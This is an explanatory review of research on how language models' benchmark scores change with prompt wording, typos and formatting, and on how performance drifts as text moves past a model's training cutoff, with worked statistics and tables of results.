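Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all four phrasings and another under only two of four. The questions' averages are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 from the overall mean of 0.75, so the item variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance across phrasings is 0 for the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, so the average prompt variance is 0.125. The total variance is 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875, and the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

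By this measure, prompt changes accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. That share stayed high at every model size, which is one reason the researchers doubt that scale solves the problem.

However, the score is a poor guide to that question. If the example included a third question that the model got wrong under every phrasing, the item variance would rise to 0.167, the prompt variance would fall to 0.083, and the brittleness score would drop from two thirds to one third, even though no answer had become more stable. A better model can also look more brittle, because once it reliably answers the easy questions, most of the remaining variance comes from borderline ones. The researchers give this explanation for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where more than half the variance came from the prompt.

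Randomness inflates the prompt share as well. If a model gets a question right half the time regardless of wording, that question still adds 0.25 to the prompt variance before averaging. Separating randomness from the effect of the prompt would require repeated runs of the same prompt, and the researchers ran each prompt once. They set Claude to always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness, and they describe the prompt share as an upper bound. The prompt share also depends on which changes they made to the prompts, since harsher changes would raise it for every model.

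### What improves with size

The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
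| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The average drop mostly shrinks as models grow. It halves between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 loses less than any open model. Qwen3 8B is an exception because it loses 16.5 points when the prompt is in quotation marks. Llama 3.3 70B is newer than Llama 3.1 70B but the same size, and it loses less from padding and added text, so some of the improvement comes from newer training rather than scale.

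The pattern is different for word-level noise, where the loss falls from 9.4 points for the small Llama to 7.1 for the large one and 6.5 for Claude, and the newer Llama does no better than the older one.

The researchers say that their results challenge the belief that scale removes prompt sensitivity, and that the leading models' sensitivity is similar to that of small open models. Their data support this comparison for word-level noise but not for padding. They resampled the six benchmarks to estimate uncertainty. For padding, the 95 percent interval was 0.2 to 4.8 points for Claude and 15.1 to 28.5 points for the small Llama. For word-level noise, the intervals of all eight models overlapped.

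For typos alone, whether larger models are less sensitive again depends on the measure. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, which has eight times as many parameters, the accuracy loss shrank from 9.3 to 8.5 to 7.5 points. But errors rose by 38, 40 and 41 percent, and the odds of a right answer fell to 0.64 times their former value in all three models. That ratio improved a little with size in the Llama 3.1 models, from 0.67 to 0.74, and was 0.79 for Claude. Typos lowered Claude's accuracy by only 4.3 points, and its larger loss of 6.5 points came from runs of extra spaces. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest Qwen model lost 18.3 points to typos, while the smaller two lost about 9.

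Part of the improvement with size may be in giving answers in the required form. *Brittlebench* let models reason freely but told them to put the chosen letter inside a marked field, and a script read only that field. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9 percent. When the prompt also contained solved examples, it scored 10.7 percent, far below chance for questions with four or five options, so it probably often failed to put any letter in the field. Hua and colleagues raised this objection to scoring, and here it applies mainly to the weakest model, whose losses make the trend with size look steep.

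The experimental set-up can affect scores more than any of the changes under study. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B solved 54 percent of the unaltered questions in *Brittlebench*, but 92 percent of a 100-question sample in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model's true ability on such problems can't differ by almost 40 points between two experiments.

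The GPT-5 row also calls for caution, because the researchers ran the model with minimal internal reasoning to save computing power. In this mode it scored 74.0 percent on the unaltered questions, below Qwen3 4B's 75.7 percent. The researchers point out that many testers use GPT-5 this way, but its losses here are weak evidence of how it behaves with more reasoning.

The most dramatic drops came on a programming test, where word-level noise cut the score of Qwen3 32B from 37.2 to 0.9 percent and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models copied the broken words into their programs, writing a variable called "number" as "numbe r", so the programs could not run. But the prompts in this test are unfinished programs, and splitting a variable's name damages the code that the model has to continue. The near-total failure is therefore a poor measure of how models handle harmless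 typos.

The effects are still large enough to matter when comparing models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most, which fits the wide differences between models in the table. Changes can also add up, and some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU score by as much as 45 percent.

### Signs of improvement in other tests

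Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for instability inside 50 open models, including cases where the final answer stayed the same. They measured how combinations of words in a question affect a model's confidence in the right answer. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. If v is the log-odds that the model gives the right answer when it can see only certain words, the joint effect of the pair is

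I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

A new template should leave such effects alone, because the question itself has not changed. So Qin and colleagues took each combination with a sizable effect, called its effect a under one template and b under another, and computed

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it reverses direction. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, which gives 0.03. The effect of a combination that also contained "NOT" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives 2.

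Average scores across many questions and five templates ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Within a family, larger models scored lower, and nearly all instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base versions. Adding solved examples lowered the scores further, and for most models the first example helped most. The same patterns appeared on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased instructions.

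Sensitivity also depended on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model passes each piece of text through only some parts of the network, so a very large model needs less computation to run. These models were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even when about as many parameters were active at a time. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the template can send the same question through different parts. If so, this design may offset some of the stability that developers gain from size.

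The improvements came mostly from combinations of a few words. Effects that depended on more than two thirds of a question's words were the least stable, and they stayed that way in larger models.

This is good evidence about the direction of the trend but weak evidence about its size. Models with lower scores did give more consistent answers. But even when two templates led to the same answer, 60 to 80 percent of the sizable effects reversed or changed by at least a factor of two, so much of the internal instability doesn't change the answer. The benefit of solved examples is also less clear when measured by accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, adding them reduced the accuracy lost to padding from 6.7 to 4.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B but increased it from 16.5 to 27.3 points for Qwen3 8B.

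Results on a practical task are consistent with the internal measure. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters judge whether passages answered a search query, and gave them several paraphrases of the instruction. The standard deviation of their performance across paraphrases fell sharply with model size.

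The trend is less reliable with images. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about pictures in 48 formats, which differed only in the option labels and the punctuation around them. On one benchmark, the spread between the best and worst format was 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 2.7 points with 32 billion. For Google's Gemma 3, the spread rose from 3.9 points with 4 billion parameters to 5.9 with 27 billion, although the small Gemma averaged only 34 percent and so may have had less room to vary. The nano and mini versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both had a spread of 4.2 points.

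Rosenthal and colleagues traced some of the variation to the tokenizer, which splits text into the chunks, called tokens, that a model reads. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter the model has to answer with never appears as a separate token. Several models did worse with formats that were split this way. Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and the model's accuracy varied the least of the seven in the main comparison. A developer can fix a problem like this without making the model larger.

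The strongest evidence that recent models are less sensitive to prompts comes from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model received 1,037 questions with three prompts. One just asked for the answer, another described an expert instructor and a method to follow, and the last asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8.

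Similar scores across prompts may only mean that the test was too small to detect an effect. Ku therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. They ruled it out in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none for two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

The small models could hardly have passed the equivalence test even if the prompt had made no difference, so this result doesn't show that small models are sensitive to prompts and large ones aren't. The small models' scores moved by at most 1.5 points between prompts. But they answered only about 60 percent of the questions correctly, and chance variation is much greater at that accuracy than near 100 percent. With 1,037 questions, the standard error of a score is about 1.5 points at 57 percent accuracy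 but only 0.3 at 98.8 percent.

The equivalence margin is also wide for a model that makes so few errors. GPT-5 got 1.2 percent of the questions wrong, so a prompt that doubled its errors would still have counted as equivalent. The three prompts were all clearly written, so the comparison didn't test the effect of typos or stray punctuation. Still, the result shows that the choice between sensible instructions hardly matters for a strong reasoning model on a task it almost always gets right.

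Ku's smaller test shows that a sensitivity result can arise by chance. On 77 questions from a single exam, one of the small models scored 53 percent with the plain prompt and 70 percent when told to give only a letter. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set of 1,037 questions.

### Does reasoning protect against typos?

A model that works through a question step by step might notice a misspelling and recover the intended word. *Brittlebench* tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with three kinds of word-level noise: typos, missing small words and extra spaces. When the model answered directly, its accuracy fell 2.79 points, from 92.00 to 89.21 percent. With written reasoning, it fell 2.38 points, from 93.02 to 90.64 percent.

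The difference of 0.41 points is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that reasoning weakly protects the model. But the noise increased errors by about the same proportion in both cases, 35 percent without reasoning and 34 percent with it. Reasoning made Claude more accurate on both clean and noisy questions.

These losses are smaller than those in the main experiment, where typos alone lowered the same model's score by 4.3 points. One reason may be that this comparison left out every question for which a script could not find an answer in the model's output. It also pooled all the questions, which gave large benchmarks more weight. The published figures do not separate the effects of these two choices.

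Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to typos when it used reasoning. They changed one character in a tenth of the words, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter, and tested the model with reasoning off and set to high. It scored about 91 percent on clean questions in both modes. Neighbouring-key typos lowered its score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it, while swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points. The older GPT-4o lost 8.0 points from neighbouring-key typos and 6.0 from swapped letters, so the newer model had no clear advantage.

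The researchers suggest that an early misreading carries over into the later reasoning steps. They could not check this because they had no access to GPT-5.4's internals.

The sample had only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The 5.4-point gap between the two modes in the comparison for wrong keys would have a standard error of about 3.5 points if the four scores behind it were independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because all four scores come from the same questions, but results are inconsistent across benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, wrong keys lowered the score by 6 points without reasoning and 23 with it. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, they lowered it by 16 points without reasoning and 8 with it. In one case, swapping letters raised the score by 3 points.

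Another flaw in the arithmetic problems is that swapping two characters can change the right answer, for example by turning 48 into 84. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the original number from the altered text. Four small open models failed on 77 percent of the problems they had previously solved when the swap hit a number, and on 33 percent otherwise. Reasoning could not repair such a question, and a person would fail on it too. *Brittlebench* avoided this by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

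The two experiments give little reason to expect reasoning to eliminate sensitivity to typos. The claim that reasoning makes it worse rests on one model and 400 questions. The evidence that reasoning helps slightly comes from far more questions, but depends on counting points rather than errors.

It is easier to explain why typos remain a problem. A familiar word is usually one or two tokens, and a misspelling breaks it into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. Filler such as "um" and "you know" also makes a prompt longer but leaves the other words intact, and it did almost no harm in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The pieces of a misspelled word also draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. When the researchers gave four open models the correct pattern of attention but left the misspelled words in place, accuracy fell further in three of them. Restoring both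 the words and the attention recovered 45 to 71 percent of the lost accuracy in three of the models.

Size does help with lighter typos, at least in this study. On the arithmetic problems, wrong-key typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 18 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 1. Swapped letters lowered their scores by 28 and 13 points. The 70B model's results come from just 100 questions per test, and they are hard to reconcile with those of GPT-5.4, which lost 11 points to wrong-key typos on a reading test where the 70B model lost 1.

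Simple fixes were unreliable. A spell-checker recovered 30 percent of the lost performance in one of four conditions and reduced performance further in two. Warning the model about typos reduced performance in all four. Asking an 8-billion-parameter model to correct the text before answering cut its score on the reading test from 73 to 13 percent, because it rewrote the passage that contained the answer.

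The newest model that any of these researchers tested is GPT-5.4, from March 2026. According to the release dates in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic has released several models since Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. It is an open question whether these newer models handle typos and odd formats better.

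### Training on many phrasings

Developers can also train for robustness directly. The simplest method is to show the model each training example under several instructions with the same meaning. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compares this with two more elaborate methods. One penalizes the model for giving different answers to paraphrases of the same question. The other pushes the model's internal representations of the paraphrases closer together.

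Training on many phrasings raised average accuracy the most, but it did not reliably stop the answer to a particular question from changing with the wording. The thesis attributes this to the effect of a phrasing depending on the question. A single template is rarely the best or worst for every question, and 54 percent of the variability on individual questions came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular question.

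Conflicts between phrasings during training are part of the cause. After each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's errors. Each phrasing produces its own gradient, and the usual method averages them. For 57 percent of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

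Suppose three phrasings would change one parameter by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4. Averaging all three gives +0.2, a much smaller step than either positive change. The thesis adapts a technique for merging separately trained models, which finds the direction with the most support and averages only the changes in that direction, giving +0.5 here. A second version first discards some of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

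When training could adjust every parameter, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual questions with little loss of accuracy. The two more elaborate alternatives did less well because their effects did not generalize. The penalty made answers consistent only on data similar to the training set, and the method that aligned internal representations tended to group prompts by answer rather than by question.

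Even ordinary training on a single instruction can make a small model less sensitive to other wordings. In Choi's search experiment, it reduced this sensitivity by 54 to 71 percent in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The model with 8 billion parameters showed no reliable change, and the outcome depended on the training instruction.

On a second task, judging whether products matched a search, the conclusion depended on the scoring method. Training seemed to have made the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to prompts when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. More than 99.8 percent of the written answers were valid labels, so unreadable replies cannot explain the difference. The thesis's tests also included no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and Choi's results suggest that a method's success in small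 models is weak evidence that it will work in larger ones.

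## How does performance change as the world moves away from the training data?

Temporal drift is the growing difference between a model's training data and the present as language, facts and tasks change. It affects every model from the day of its release. Developers can train a model on many phrasings of the same question, but they can't train it on future text. How much performance suffers depends on what has changed.

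### What changes over time

The most obvious changes are to facts. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) uses the examples of the president's name and the team that the basketball player LeBron James plays for. A change in either is concept shift.

New names and words also enter the language. "COVID-19" does not appear in text from before the pandemic, so a model trained earlier has no information about the words that usually surround it. This is covariate shift because the input is new.

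The mix of topics also changes, even when every topic is familiar. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) use the term label shift for a change in P(y), the frequency of each correct answer. If a science archive used to receive one machine learning paper for every ten physics papers and now receives equal numbers, a program that learned the old proportions will assign too few papers to machine learning.

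Finally, the tasks people set change. The WildChat experiment showed this for user requests, and it can also happen to a formal test. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) had to restore three subject labels to test models on papers from 2007 to 2022, because arXiv, an online archive of research papers, has since replaced them. The test marks a model wrong if it gives the current label for such a paper, even though that label is now correct.

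### News from after the training period

Researchers often measure drift by how well a model predicts text, because this needs no questions or answer key. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely words.

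*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of drift in modern language models. It tested two models, each with 287 million parameters, on articles from 2018 and 2019. One, called the time-stratified model, was trained only on text published up to September 2017. The control model was trained on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019 but none of the test articles.

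The control was necessary because text from some months is harder to predict than text from others, for example when articles are longer. A rise in one model's perplexity from January to December might only reflect this difference in difficulty. Comparing two models on text from the same month controls for it.

| Test text | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, outdated model | Increase | Share of control's training text from the test years |
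|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% | 35% |
| Research abstracts | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% | 15% |

The outdated model did worse on all three collections, and its disadvantage grew from month to month. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same pattern with five earlier test periods and with German news. They also trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the end of the training period back six months at a time, as far as September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between the training and test periods widened.

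The size of the increase is harder to interpret because it depends on both the control and the outdated model. The 16 percent figure comes from the collection where over a third of the control's training text was from the test years. Where only 6 percent of it was, the increase was 6 percent. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger increases to this difference in the share of text from the test years.

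The outdated model's performance fell most on proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on the names of people who had become prominent or changed office, such as Jair Bolsonaro and Mike Pompeo, and on terms such as "MeToo". Its predictions got worse faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Performance fell less per word on common nouns, but they are so frequent that they largely determined the overall trend.

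To study new vocabulary, the researchers picked out 287 words that were common in the test articles but either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. One was "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The outdated model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. On a new word's first appearance in an article, perplexity was 695. When the word appeared again, perplexity fell to 76 if the first mention was still within the stretch of text the model could read, but was over 2,700 if it wasn't. The model could therefore use a new word it had just read, although it had learned little or nothing about the word in training.

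Models that predicted text less well also answered factual questions less accurately. Lazaridou and colleagues trained models on news up to the end of each year from 2012 to 2019 and asked them who held various government posts in 2019. Accuracy dropped substantially as the training data got older.

They then trained an outdated model with 448 million parameters to test whether size helps. The extra parameters improved prediction throughout but did not slow the decay. The larger model's perplexity was 5.5 percent lower than that of the smaller outdated model, but it rose relative to the small control's at about the same rate. By late 2019, the small control, trained on current data, had lower perplexity than the large outdated model on both news collections.

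The larger model in this experiment was only about 1.6 times the size of the smaller one, and a difference in slope that is not statistically significant could still be real. The largest open models in *Brittlebench* have more than 150 times as many parameters as the larger model here. The experiment shows that recent data can help more than a modest increase in size, but not what a very large increase would do.

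### One model for each year of the web

In an October 2026 paper, Thomas and colleagues measured drift in more detail by training a separate model on each year of web text. They used three collections that developers use for pretraining, all drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive that has repeatedly copied large parts of the web. The longest collection runs from 2013 to 2025. Each model had 411 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens.

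Let L(s, t) be the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on text from year t. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term is the loss of a model trained on the test year. Subtracting it removes the effect of some years being harder to predict. *Mind the Gap* used its control model for the same purpose. Suppose a model trained on text from 2016 has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020, and a model trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 3.00 on the same text. The excess loss is 0.10, so the older model's perplexity is e^0.10 ≈ 1.11 times the newer model's. The 16 percent increase in *Mind the Gap* corresponds to a difference in loss of 0.15.

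In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly as they moved further apart. It was also higher when models were trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the reverse. This matters because developers always train models on past data and use them later.

The mathematics of excess loss helps to explain this asymmetry. If both models had learned their years perfectly, the excess loss would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two years' text:

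ΔL(s, t) = Σ Pₜ(x) ln [Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)]

The formula weights each piece of text x by how common it is in the test year. For example, a word might make up 1 in 100,000 words in 2019 and 1 in 1,000 in 2020, while all other words keep their relative proportions. Counting single words only, this change adds 0.0036 to the 2019 model's excess loss on 2020 text, but only 0.0009 to the 2020 model's excess loss on 2019 text. A word that vanished as suddenly would have the opposite effect. But many names and terms, such as "COVID-19", arrive suddenly and then stay in use, so unexpected words are more common in text from after a model's training year than in text from before it.

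How the archive collects pages also affects the results. Each page is dated by the year Common Crawl copied it, but each crawl includes many pages written long before. This older text makes backward prediction easier for a model trained on the 2020 crawl, for example. It also makes the language of neighbouring years look more alike than it was.

Changes in coverage have the opposite effect. In 2017 Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of distinct sites doubled in one of the three collections and tripled in the other two, and the mix of topics changed more sharply than in any other year. A model trained on text from 2016 and tested on text from 2018 is therefore tested on different websites as well as newer writing. This can't explain the whole trend, because the text also grew steadily less similar to the 2013 text in other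 years. Machine-written text may have recently added to the change. In the two collections that extend far enough, the amount of text that a detector flagged as AI-written was flat until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and then rose steeply.

These results describe the web better than they describe today's models. A commercial model is far larger and is trained on text from many years at once, so it doesn't lose its knowledge of 2016 when it learns about 2020. The models compared were also all the same size, so the experiment didn't test whether scale reduces excess loss.

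### Scores that depend on the year

Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on dated questions, with no web access and reasoning turned off. In one task, the models read a paragraph from a scientific paper with its citations removed and used a list of titles and abstracts to choose the paper that belonged in each gap. Their scores were lower on papers published in 2025 than on those published in 2012. In another task, the models answered short factual questions based on news articles from 2007 to 2020 without seeing the articles, and their scores rose over that period.

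The rise shows that a score depends on the period the questions come from. One possible reason is that the training data contain more text about recent events than about those of 2007. The rise doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 is unaffected by temporal drift, because the news articles end in 2020, years before the model's release, and so contain nothing from after its training cutoff.

The fall in performance on citations needs similar care, since most of those papers also appeared well before the model was trained. The task itself may have become harder, because the list of options contains the papers cited anywhere in the source paper and gets longer if scientists cite more work than they used to.

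Whatever the cause, old test results are a poor guide to future ones. Most benchmarks pool questions from many years into a single score. Thomas and colleagues instead treated yearly or monthly scores as a time series and tried to predict the next one. They tested 13 open models, six of them both with and without reasoning, on 12 datasets that include patents, court decisions and medical research. They also used published results from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated test of programming problems. The table gives the average error of four prediction methods, in points out of 100.

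| Prediction of the next score | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Average that favours recent scores | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using only the most recent score reduced the yearly error by 35 percent, and Chronos-2 did slightly better, at 37 percent. The 35 percent reduction is only about one point, so the average model's score changes slowly on these tasks. For monthly scores, using more than the latest result helped, probably because a single month's score is noisy.

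The gain on LiveCodeBench was much larger, at about seven points. Older programming problems may be easier for a model because it saw their solutions in training, which could make scores change at the cutoff without any drift. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only scores from after each model's cutoff, both to make the predictions and to test them. Using the most recent score still reduced the error by 39 percent. Scores evidently keep changing after the cutoff, but this doesn't show whether the models are ageing or the contest problems are changing in difficulty.

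Pooling past scores can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In a test of sorting papers into 172 subject categories by title, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average past score for all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, but the smaller Qwen3 32B with reasoning performed best in 10 of them. Across the yearly comparisons, methods that took account of time roughly halved the number of choices that fell more than two points short of the best model.

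A better forecast doesn't always improve the choice of model, however. If next month's questions are harder for every model, a method that predicts the drop will have a smaller error, but the models will stay in the same order. For monthly scores, predicting this shared change accounted for most of the advantage of using the latest result. Once the researchers removed the shared change, the reduction in error fell from 20 to 3 percent, and the latest result was worse than the pooled average at picking the best model.

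### Why a training cutoff is not a sharp line

All this assumes that a model's training data end on a known date. Developers usually publish a cutoff, but a single date can misrepresent the model's knowledge.

Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for software developers, has listed two dates for each model: when its training data end, and the date up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025. In a later version, from the time of Claude Opus 4.7, the dates are zero to five months apart, depending on the model. Such a gap is to be expected, because people go on writing about an event for years, and training data that end soon after the event miss much of that writing.

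Language models can contain little information about the last months before their training cutoff. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a large collection of facts drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 2.7 million had dates. The number of facts fell steeply in the months before the model's reported cutoff of June 2024, and fewer than 20 were from June or later. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024), Wallat, Jatowt and Anand had already noted that older models did surprisingly badly on fairly new information.

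Old copies of web pages are a second reason. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose text had the lowest perplexity.

RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, best matched Wikipedia as it was in 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the training data, which contained several old copies of a page for each up-to-date one. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia pages in it were versions from before 2023, which had come in through Common Crawl. Deduplication programs had missed many of them because the copies differed in small details, such as spacing or citation numbers.

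Developers can shift this balance. The Pile, an open collection of training data, deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. Removing the Pile's duplicates moved the effective cutoff earlier. The effective cutoff did not vary with model size within the Pythia family, which has models with up to 12 billion parameters, or within the LLaMA family, whose models have between 7 and 65 billion. Cheng and colleagues note that this is expected, since models of every size in a family learn from the same data.

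The effective cutoff also depends on how researchers measure it. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In [year] there" and checked whether a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present- or future-tense verb such as "is" was more likely to come next. The year in which the present and future tenses overtake the past indicates when the model's "now" begins. Across 13 models without instruction tuning, this year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data, while the Wikipedia method's estimate was 2.71 years away. Llama 3.1 8B has training data up to December 2023, but the tense method gives 2022 and the Wikipedia method gives May 2019. These dates are compatible because the methods measure different things. A user who asks about a frequently revised page may get an answer that is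 years older than the stated cutoff suggests.

News questions test this more directly. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used a program to find the dates when the average score dropped. The average for xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November. The average for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for it.

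Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an initial round of training ended in early 2023 and that later rounds added less complete information. Their figures also allow another explanation for the first drop, which is that Claude answered less often but just as accurately. The instructions told models to answer "I don't know" when unsure, and Claude declined 29 percent of questions before the first drop and 47 percent after it. If a refusal scores zero, its average on the questions it answered was 1.75 in both periods. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's average on the questions it attempted fell from about 0.77 to 0.28.

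The date of Claude's first drop is also suspicious because Google's Gemma 3 27B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two Mistral models all had their first drop within a week of it. Four companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training at almost the same time. A change in the news questions or in a shared source of web data would explain the coincidence better.

A model may have learned a new fact and still give the old one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 recent models on places that Vietnam merged into others in its 2025 administrative reform. Without a date in the prompt, 12 of the models gave only the old names in at least 89 percent of cases. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 6 to 70 percent. Many of the models that gave outdated answers had learned about the reform, as their answers showed when the question mentioned it. The likely causes of the outdated answers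 are an effective training cutoff earlier than the stated one and the large amount of older text that uses the old names. A question that doesn't mention the reform therefore underestimates what such a model has learned. If test questions do mention it, the results will overestimate how well the model serves someone who just types an old address.

### Where time does little harm

Drift matters much less when the prompt contains the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 with questions about them. One model was trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the other on text up to the end of 2009. Both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first model did as well as the second because it could copy the answers from the articles.

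Some tasks also depend on features that change slowly. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti trained small neural networks on all the data up to a given date, tested them on that period and on every later one, and measured the average loss of performance. They used three tasks:

- For research papers from 2000 to 2025, the networks had to choose among seven subject categories.
- For Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, they had to predict the star rating from the text.
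- For American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, they had to classify the pupil as male or female.

The networks trained to sort papers had an AUC of 97 to 98 percent on papers from the training period and lost only about 3 points on later ones. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a paper that belongs to a category above one that doesn't. The type of network made hardly any difference. But on reviews, the error of the worst-affected network rose by about 18 percent. On portraits, the accuracy of the best networks fell from about 93 to 79 percent as hairstyles, clothes and photographs changed.

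Holzinger and Colletti attribute the difference to what each task requires. A paper's topic is clear from its vocabulary, which changes slowly, whereas a star rating depends on how customers express themselves. The networks that learned those habits of expression most closely had the lowest error at first but then lost the most accuracy. The same happened with the portraits.

The small loss on papers is less reassuring than it looks. With an AUC of 97 to 98 percent, a network misranks two or three of every hundred pairs, so losing another three points roughly doubles its errors. All the text networks also used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn words into numbers. A network trained on papers up to 2005 could therefore benefit from vocabulary that RoBERTa had learned from much later text, whereas a real system would have no access to future text. The task was also easy. An earlier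 study that Holzinger and Colletti cite found a drop of about 20 percent on a related test with many more categories.

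## Does a lower score after the cutoff show drift or memorised questions?

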